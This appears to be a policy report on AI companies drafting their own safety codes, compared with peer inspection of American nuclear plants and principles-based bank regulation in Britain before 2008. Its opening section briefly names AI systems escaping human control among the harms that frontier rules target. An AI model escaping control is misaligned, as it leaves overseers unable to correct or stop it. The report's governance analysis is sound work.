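# Lessons for AI Codes from Industry Self-Regulation in Nuclear Power and Finance

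## What are developer-drafted AI codes, and why compare them with nuclear power and finance?

A developer-drafted code is a set of safety rules for artificial intelligence that AI developers write, or help to write, and then have to follow. Most such rules concern "frontier" models, the most capable ones at any given time, and most deal with severe harms, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems escaping human control. Developers help draft the rules because they know the most about their models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that much of what a regulator would need to judge a model's risks is either proprietary information or know-how that only insiders have.

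The danger of letting AI companies draft their own codes is that they will write rules that suit themselves. Other industries faced this problem long ago, and writers on AI governance look to two of them for guidance. American nuclear operators inspect and rate one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees presented this as self-regulation that worked. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks by broad principles and left much of the detail to the banks, an approach that lost its reputation in the 2008 financial crisis.

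### Three forms of code

The simplest form of developer-drafted code is a company's own safety framework, its published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) says a framework should contain tiers of risk with matching safeguards, security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), a plan for serious incidents, and some internal oversight. The framework depends on thresholds. A company names a capability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and commits to certain safeguards before it releases a model that has it. But the company also chooses the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the whole document. Anthropic rewrote its framework and, Thomas reports, abandoned its safety guarantee for new releases, arguing that unilateral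 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less closely tied to the companies, and is developer-drafted only in a loose sense. Thirteen independent experts wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European Commission's AI Office appointed them and ran the process from September 2024 until the code was published in July 2025. According to the Commission, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model developers, smaller firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. The Act states these duties briefly, and the code's chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security explain how to meet them.

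So the developers commented on successive drafts, as other participants did, but did not write the code. The chairs also met them in separate workshops for model providers. Their earlier work probably mattered as much as their comments. Under the safety chapter, each signatory commits to adopting a safety and security framework, as several companies had done before the drafting began. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses, as Meta did, has the same duties but must show compliance some other way.

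Companies can also write standards jointly through an industry body. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and it already coordinates risk management among its members. According to Thomas, these include every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI. Membership is voluntary, and no government agency supervises the forum.

### From self-regulation to the supervised SRO

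These arrangements differ mainly in how much a public authority is involved. In self-regulation, an industry sets and polices rules for its own members. In co-regulation, industry helps to write or apply rules that a public authority approves or enforces. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that has binding powers over its members and is overseen by a government agency. An SRO is technically a form of co-regulation, but it is much more formal than the other forms.

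| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What the government does | Can a developer stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework with no law behind it | The company | Nothing | Yes |
| Industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies together | Nothing | Yes |
| Company safety framework under a state law | The company | Requires the company to publish one | No, if the law covers it |
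| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, with developers' input | Approves the code and enforces the Act | Yes, but the Act still applies |
| Supervised SRO | The industry body | Approves the rules and hears appeals | No |

The state laws are hard to classify. A company that must publish a framework is no longer purely regulating itself, but it still decides most of what the framework requires. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to this arrangement in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, because the laws do not guarantee that a framework is any good. ARI would give developers real input into the standards but have government write them.

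### How FINRA works

American AI companies that propose an industry regulator usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for securities brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Thomas describes how this arrangement works.

A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. Public companies have more choice, because they can pick which stock exchange to list on, and each exchange is also a self-regulatory organization with its own rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Because every broker is a member, almost any trade in American securities involves at least one party that answers to FINRA.

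FINRA writes those rules itself, on matters including customer protection, staff supervision, record-keeping and money laundering. A wholesale revision must go through public comment and win the SEC's approval before it takes effect, a process that often takes a few months. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. Congress could hardly work at that speed, which is a large part of why the model appeals to people writing about AI.

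FINRA also enforces the rules. Its staff monitor and examine firms and investigate suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it, or bar it permanently, which puts a broker out of business. A firm that disputes a decision appeals first within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC also has a say in who runs FINRA, and currently requires a majority of its directors to come from outside the industry. Some of these safeguards were responses to scandals. In 1994 economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to be watching those dealers, and the SEC then required more varied boards, with seats for the public. FINRA also failed to catch Bernie Madoff, whose brokerage was a member, and set up a whistleblower office after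 his fraud came to light.

### Laws and proposals as of December 2026

In the United States, only states have backed safety frameworks with laws. As of August 2026, ARI counted three such states. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the emerging consensus. OpenAI wants Congress to base a federal law on what these measures have in common, then override state laws that cover the same risks. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic opposes such an override unless the federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal.

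In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft of a federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that it would require the top developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. The draft assigns the audits to "independent verification organizations", which would make the system closer to ordinary regulation with private inspectors than to a self-regulatory organization (SRO).

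Google's proposal, published on 25 June, suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it and hold a final veto. Any company that has developed a frontier model would become a member. Until experts work out a test of what a model can do, a model could count as frontier if its training took 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives.

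At first the FARO would not judge whether a company's safety rules were good ones. Each developer would publish its own framework, outside auditors would check once a year whether it had followed that framework, and the developer would attest as much to the FARO before releasing a materially new model. Audits of substance would come later, once the FARO had standards to audit against. Google also asks for some protections for the companies: auditors would see a predefined set of documents, companies could correct problems before a report became final, and the reports would go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), announcing the paper as Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary". That sits oddly beside the paper's own precedents, which it describes as bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". (One of them, the American Medical Association,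 is a body that no doctor has to join.)

Three weeks later, on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body similar to FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). According to Fortune (2026), the leading labs would fund the body, its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, and it would run its own safety and security tests on frontier models. Reviews would be voluntary at first, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, so the body would initially have less power than FINRA.

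Within a week of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, which ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was partly a response to companies' annoyance at case-by-case intervention. The government had just imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and had pressed OpenAI into changing another model before release.

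A securities regulator is an odd choice to oversee AI safety. Fortune explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has a statute that expressly lets it delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and supervise them. This looks too strong, since Congress has given the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission a comparable role over the body that sets reliability standards for the power grid. Google cites that arrangement as another precedent.

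By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026), which added that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, the day after that report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

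On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* broke the news that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. According to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they had wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Neither account says the draft order was Bessent's plan, though the two sound alike.

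The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Whether it would test models itself was still in dispute, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of that work. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. At last report it had no chief executive and no settled membership, and nobody had said how it would enforce its standards. The companies modeled the authority on FINRA, but FINRA's power over brokers comes from a statute that requires them to join and an agency that can overrule FINRA, and the plan includes neither.

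The wider industry had not agreed on a form of oversight either. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies in November and found that Anthropic wanted a new federal agency with power to block a release, while Meta rejected any review before release. They describe OpenAI as silent on whether CAISI should be able to halt a model, but in its June blueprint OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, and explicitly left the decision to the developer.

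### Why nuclear power and finance

In both nuclear power and finance, firms knew things that the state did not. Nuclear operators knew how their plants ran from day to day, and banks knew their own loans, trades and risk models. The state relied on that knowledge and on the firms' judgement in using it. Any government that lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks takes a similar risk.

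The two cases differ in kind, though, and the word "self-regulation" tends to obscure the difference. INPO is a private body that nuclear operators created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It works alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept its own rules and inspectors. Thomas classes INPO as a self-regulatory organisation without a supervisor. In finance, principles-based regulation was public regulation throughout. The FSA had statutory powers and wrote the principles, but it left the banks to work out much of what those principles required of them.

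This affects which AI code each case can inform. The Standards Authority that its founders planned in September would resemble INPO, with companies setting standards for one another and no agency above them. A state law that requires a developer to publish a safety framework, but largely lets it decide the content, is closer to the FSA's approach. FINRA matches neither case because it is an industry body whose rules need an agency's approval. INPO's standards need no such approval, and no industry body wrote the FSA's principles.

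## How did American nuclear operators come to police one another, and did it make plants safer?

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and made things worse. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the gas that escaped gave local residents no detectable radiation dose above the background level.

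The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators caught the problem in time. But nobody passed a usable warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012) found that all three major nuclear accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had precursors, often at another site or in another country.

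A commission appointed by President Carter said the industry should set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. By the end of 1980, every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million.

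The utilities joined because they feared one another's mistakes. The head of Detroit Edison told fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted from Rees in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*). Because electricity has other sources, the public could have demanded the closure of every reactor in the country after a second accident. Federal law also tied the companies together financially, since the Price-Anderson Act requires every other reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance will pay.

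In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees bases his argument on this shared fate, in which one firm's accident harms every firm in the industry. Shared fate gives operators a reason to care how other plants are run, but it doesn't set standards for running them or get a stubborn utility to meet those standards. Rees thought INPO did both. It created an "industrial morality", a set of common standards that operators came to see as duties. Many of these standards came from the nuclear navy, where INPO's early leaders had served, and they replaced a habit of running reactors much like coal plants. INPO also organized peer pressure against companies that fell short. Rees called this combination communitarian regulation.

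He didn't think INPO could work alone. It had no power to close a plant, but a utility that ignored its peers risked having the NRC do so. Gunningham and Rees (1997) later made a more general case for self-regulation, arguing that economists had largely ignored it and that regulatory theorists had dismissed it too soon. They also saw a role for outside pressure and the state.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

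INPO starts by sending its own staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities to inspect a plant at work. They assess how well the plant's workers know their jobs, the state of the equipment, the written procedures and the management. By 2010 INPO had done more than 1,200 of these inspections, or about 16 per plant.

The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, with the managers in the room, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At first INPO sent its written reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame those running the weaker plants. Rees read dozens and found them suspiciously tactful. Chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal, and INPO's writers were "pulling their punches". INPO therefore began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's head, James Ellis, later said discussions had become franker.

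Once a year, though, INPO gathers the chief executives and shows them the ratings on slides, company by company, starting with the best. One executive told Rees that those with 1s "puff up" with pride, while those with 4s and 5s sit uneasily through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), attendance is compulsory, and the executives with the worst ratings have to explain to the others what they plan to do.

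If embarrassment fails, INPO can make follow-up visits, write to the chief executive and finally appeal to the company's board. It also has some financial leverage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. NEIL covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power during a long shutdown. According to slides from a talk at CSIS, a Washington research institute, a plant's INPO rating affects both its premium and its coverage. Jack Devanney, who writes in favor of nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. As NEIL's owners, the utilities also have a direct interest in not insuring a badly run plant cheaply.

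The NRC can read INPO's reports, but *Nuclear regulation*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found no evidence that the agency was substituting them for its own inspections.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of this peer policing was at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. On January 11, 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long confidential letter setting out the history. The company's president then forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

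INPO had seen the trouble early, in December 1984, when its inspectors found performance declining and a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. Plant managers believed that headquarters might overrule them if they became stricter. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and rated the plant 5. The executives were so defensive at the meeting afterwards that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 Pate met the top two executives privately about an error with the control rods, and INPO sent a small team to check on progress. An inspection that October found some improvement, and the rating improved from 5 to 4.

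Philadelphia Electric was also under pressure from the government. In June 1986 the NRC fined it $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and in November the agency's chairman met the company's chief executive to express concern.

A report from inside the control room led to the plant's shutdown. Late in 1986 the company had put six General Electric engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional, which the operators resented. The engineers told the company's management what they saw. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the agency ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses in the company's own investigation described rubber-band fights, video games, and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

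Even then the company treated this as a problem with the operators. It had asked INPO for a panel of industry advisers, but when the panel told senior executives that headquarters shared the blame, the executives resisted. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from the investigation.

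By then Pate had bypassed the executives, briefing a committee of the board in August. In his January letter, he called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies to the NRC, to the plant's co-owners, and to NEIL, which in 1984 had made access to INPO's reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric. Austin resigned on February 3, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Other top managers took "early retirement", and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

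Taylor and Wolak, following Rees, present Peach Bottom as an example of INPO's power to enforce its recommendations. But their account leaves out the NRC's shutdown order, and INPO's letters pointing back to its earlier warnings look much less powerful once that order is included. INPO diagnosed the problem 27 months before the plant closed. In that time its low ratings, letters and private meetings failed to fix the problem, and INPO had just raised the plant's rating when the engineers went to the NRC. INPO's pressure helped remove the company's leaders, but only after the government had stopped the reactors and losses were mounting.

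### Did plants become safer?

INPO's leaders can point to impressive figures. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported in 2010 that output had risen from 63% of capacity to 91%, and that a plant's automatic shutdowns had fallen from seven a year to none. But high output is only loose evidence of safety. In research the NRC published, a plant's operating hours and outage rate were unrelated to five of the agency's safety indicators.

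David and colleagues conducted the most careful plant-level study, which examined unplanned outages across 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. Most unplanned outages begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown of the reactor. A scram at high power puts severe stress on equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail, so fewer scrams should mean less risk of a serious accident.

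Simple counts of outages can mislead, because a plant that is already shut cannot have one, and because the risk changes with the time since the last major repairs. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of a run, given that the plant had kept running until then. In simplified form, their model was:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here t is the time since the plant started up, and h₀(t) is a baseline risk common to all plants. The model estimates a separately for each plant in each of three periods, while bx adjusts for factors such as time since refueling. Comparing a plant's values of a across the periods shows how its risk changed.

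Average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant had a significant increase. The plants with the worst early records generally improved most, though some of that improvement would be expected by chance, since plants picked out at their worst tend to look better later. Peach Bottom was an exception. In 1986–91 its two reactors still had about 95% of the average risk of the late 1970s, nearly twice what had become normal, so INPO's inspectors were evidently right to worry about it.

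Plants improved, at least on this measure, but it's much harder to say how much of that INPO caused. Every utility had joined by the end of 1980, which leaves no group of non-members for comparison, and the NRC was changing at the same time. After the accident it required better control rooms and more training, and it inspected plants more closely. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. David and colleagues describe the safety effort as "NRC-led".

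Most of the decline came after 1985, which is equally consistent with INPO's increased authority and with the NRC's long shutdowns. According to the CSIS slides, some members resisted INPO for its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

One study, Khan's MIT master's thesis *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), tried to isolate INPO's effect. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry, then connected it to an existing model of a utility. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, INPO's work in the simulation led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This shows that sharing lessons could plausibly have such an effect, but the result depends on Khan's assumptions about learning and can't replace a comparison between real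 plants with and without INPO.

Stricter public regulation that predated INPO may explain part of the safety record. Licensing became much tougher around 1970. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that a reactor whose operating license took 1% longer to review later had about 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents a month. He adjusted for the reactor's age, technology and political surroundings, but says the data cannot prove that the longer reviews caused the difference.

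Financial incentives may also have made plants safer. From the late 1980s, some states let utilities earn more when their reactors produced more, which gave them a reason to prevent breakdowns. Later, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared those reactors with the unsold ones, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. An LSE summary of the work (2014) notes that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. When Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, the effect became much smaller and less significant. The median sale was also in 2001, far too late to explain the improvement that David and colleagues measured.

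INPO worked directly on training and on the operating mistakes that cause shutdowns, so it probably deserves some of the credit, though nobody has shown how much.

### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO's effect on safety is harder to judge because it keeps its ratings private. Outsiders cannot check whether a plant with a bad rating usually improves, or how often INPO gives a good rating to a bad plant. Blandford and May call this a good balance, because general lessons become public and people criticize one another more honestly in private. Rees's experience with the early reports supports their view. But the secrecy also means that the public has to take INPO's success largely on trust. In 1996, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, argued that neither the industry nor the NRC had earned that trust, pointing to serious safety problems that had gone unresolved for years.

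Blandford and May found a pattern that may help explain such delays. After accidents, companies were more likely to adopt lessons that also made their plants more efficient, such as better operating procedures, than lessons that cost money now to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as flood defenses. Much of INPO's work is profitable for utilities. One of its executives told Camacho that even a very simple scram costs about $10 million to recover from. A utility that prevents scrams is therefore usually saving money.

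At Davis-Besse, safety and profit conflicted. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was still holding in the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years despite INPO visits and NRC inspections. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the company resisted and got several more weeks to run it. The company later admitted that employees had misled the agency about the lid's condition.

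Congress's auditors criticized the NRC over the case in a report that the essay *Testing the NRC* calls "scathing". The failure also counts against INPO, since peer inspection is meant to catch plants that let their standards slip. Peach Bottom's managers had also hidden the extent of their problems from INPO. Inspectors who visit every year or two depend heavily on what a company's staff tell them, and the industry's shared fate does not always persuade staff to disclose problems.

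### New reactor companies hesitate to join

All the utilities that run American nuclear plants still belong to INPO. But many of the companies now designing reactors are startups, and some are less interested in joining. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, because INPO's methods might need to change for small reactors and the NRC had not yet settled its own rules for them.

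Participation was better outside the pilot program, where eleven reactor suppliers had joined INPO and seven more companies had signed confidentiality agreements with it. Many of the startups also had nothing to inspect yet. Still, several planned to own and run their reactors, and new companies haven't had decades to see INPO's advice reduce their costs. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape.

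The new companies and the NRC may both be underestimating how much nuclear operators share the same fate. The NRC was planning to cut inspections in 2026, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture was strong. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO is voluntary, and it needed the NRC at Peach Bottom. If the NRC cuts back because it trusts INPO, new companies that stay outside INPO will face less pressure from both.

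### The offshore oil copy

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster called INPO's leaders to testify that August. William Reilly, its co-chairman, told reporters that the commission might propose a similar body for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation. Nuclear executives encouraged the idea. One told Claims Journal that such a body would have spread lessons about drilling and well pressure long before the accident.

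In January 2011, the commission recommended an industry safety institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. The Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization that year. The center shares safety data and accredits the firms that audit offshore operators. It does not send in its own inspectors and then rank the companies in front of one another's chief executives, which is the part of INPO's approach that Rees thought mattered most.

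Oil companies did share a fate to some extent, since the government responded to the spill by halting deepwater drilling by every company, not just BP. But the halt lasted only months, and the country could not give up oil as easily as it could stop building reactors. Oil companies also compete for leases and guard their drilling methods, whereas most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost little by helping one another.

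## What did the 2008 crisis show about regulating banks by principles?

### Principles and rules

A regulator that wants brokers to carry out customers' orders promptly could write a rule that brokers must execute any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Or it could write a principle that brokers must pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. The law professor Julia Black (2008) uses these examples in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* to explain the trade-off between rules and principles.

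Anyone can check whether a broker has followed the rule. But a broker can avoid it by combining small orders into a large one, and some customers would get a better price if the broker took longer. The principle covers both situations, but the broker and the regulator may disagree about what is fair, and the broker may learn this only when the regulator starts an investigation. Adding definitions and exceptions to the rule helps up to a point, but each addition can open new gaps. Black thinks certainty depends less on the wording than on whether firms, regulators and tribunals all understand it the same way.

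Principles are most useful when somebody does something the rule-writers never imagined. Five Citigroup traders in London developed a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and they then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up almost £10 million in profit, relying only on two principles, about taking care and controlling risk.

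### What the FSA expected of firms

The FSA had eleven Principles for Business, which required firms to act with integrity, manage their risks responsibly and treat customers fairly, among other things. It never relied on these alone, and its rulebook was still several thousand pages long, partly because European law required a lot of detail.

The FSA's eleven principles grew out of ten that the Securities and Investments Board issued in 1992. Before the FSA, self-regulatory organisations supervised much of British finance under the board, which had no power to make them amend their rules. According to Black, the board issued its principles mainly to establish its authority over these organisations.

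In April 2007 the FSA published a paper giving four reasons for relying more on principles. It said that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct, such as selling unsuitable financial products to the public. It also said that principles would last longer in a fast-changing market, and that senior managers and small firms could actually read them. The FSA thought that having many rules encouraged firms to satisfy the letter of the law and ignore its purpose.

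London was also competing with New York for financial business, and politicians promoted principles as a reason to choose London. Firms stood to gain directly, too. Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise* reported that firms with good management and controls could get lighter supervision and potentially lower capital requirements. (A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.)

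That offer depended on meta-regulation, in which a regulator checks a firm's internal controls rather than its conduct directly. All regulators do some of this because they can't watch every firm all the time, but the FSA made it central to its approach. A bank, however, designs its controls to serve its own aims, and Black points out that firms wouldn't need regulating if their aims always matched the regulator's.

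In a later paper, *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2010) distinguishes principles in the rulebook from principles in practice. A regulator that uses principles in practice discusses with firms what a requirement is for, judges them by results, and negotiates before punishing. It also gives firms more responsibility for working out what to do and relies on their internal controls. British Columbia's securities regulator worked in much this way even though a new law written around principles never came into force. A regulator can also have admirable principles in its rulebook but apply them as a checklist. So we can infer little from the FSA's eleven principles about how it supervised any particular bank.

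### Guidance written by trade associations

The FSA also let industry write some of the detail, which is the closest match in British finance to a developer-drafted code. Under a scheme that began in September 2007, a trade association could write guidance on how to meet the FSA's requirements and ask the FSA to confirm it. In *Industry Guidance key role in Principles-Based Regulation* (2007), the FSA said it would not take action against a firm that had complied with confirmed guidance on the issue.

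According to Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval*, this protection bound only the FSA. Courts and the ombudsman who handles customers' complaints could still find against a firm that had followed the guidance. The FSA had considered offering a "safe harbour", which would have required changes to its rulebook, but preferred what it called a "sturdy breakwater". It described the guidance as a "shield" for firms and not a "sword" for the regulator, and firms were free to ignore it and comply some other way.

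The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the scheme when it replaced the FSA as conduct regulator in 2013, can still use industry guidance against firms to some extent. The FCA's *List of industry guidance* explains that once the regulator has established a breach, it may use the guidance to help judge how serious the breach was and whether the firm could have known that its conduct fell short.

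The FCA's *Confirmation criteria* also sets conditions for trade associations. They must identify the requirement their guidance explains and must not present the guidance as the only way to comply. If it directly affects consumers, they must consider consumers' interests, and if the effect is large, the regulator may write the rule or guidance itself. The guidance must also be free and public, although some trade associations had wanted to keep theirs for members.

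The first three pieces of industry guidance that the FSA confirmed came from MiFID Connect, a group of trade associations, and dealt with outsourcing, investment research and whether products suited their buyers. The FSA handled money laundering similarly, cutting its own rules to two pages and relying on guidance from an industry steering group. Black calls this "low-hanging fruit", because the deleted rules had mostly repeated the law or the group's guidance.

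The confirmed guidance scheme started less than two weeks before the run on Northern Rock, and none of its first three pieces of guidance concerned how a bank should fund itself. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the scheme for the banking crisis, and the crisis is very weak evidence of whether trade associations write good guidance when a regulator has to approve it. The crisis did test the FSA's reliance on banks' own management.

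### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in the north-east of England that borrowed heavily in the financial markets to fund its loans. Those markets froze in August 2007. In September the Bank of England had to lend it emergency money, and customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

The FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, so that supervisors would notice new risks as they appeared, but Black reports that the monitoring was remote and ad hoc. The rest of the FSA assumed its supervisors were watching the bank far more closely than they were. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel decided about eighteen months before the run that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision, and extended the time between major risk reviews from two years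 to three.

The FSA's internal auditors later found that the supervisors had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets deteriorated. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that managers had not checked the quality of the supervisors' work and that some key meetings had gone unrecorded. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had not been acceptable. But he also said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

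Much of this was poor supervision. Regulating by principles did not require the FSA to skip its meeting notes, and a regulator with a stricter rulebook could have neglected the bank just as badly. The FSA's board took a similar view at the time. According to Insurance Age's *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock*, the board reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" after considering the audit.

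Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, thought the problem went deeper. In evidence to Parliament, quoted by Black, he said that regulators in Britain and elsewhere had put too much faith in markets' ability to correct themselves. They therefore saw their job as making sure that a bank had the right systems and procedures, not as questioning its overall strategy, and they left its managers to make sensible decisions.

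Turner also blamed politicians. He said nobody had pressed the FSA to examine banks' business models more closely. The pressure had been to explain why it was so intrusive: "Can you not make your regulation a bit more light touch?" Turner had an institution to defend and so a reason to spread the blame, but the competition with New York supports his account. A regulator that drove banks away from London would have been in political trouble immediately, while one that missed a risk might have gone years before anybody noticed.

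By March 2009 Sants was saying that a "principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". This overstates the role of bad character, because an honest banker can believe in a dangerous business model. Black found serious weaknesses in how large financial firms organised themselves to control risk. Their risk and compliance staff were relatively badly paid, and the people running the business tended to overlook them. A supervisor who relied on those departments was therefore relying on some of the least influential people in the firm.

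### Voluntary supervision of American investment banks

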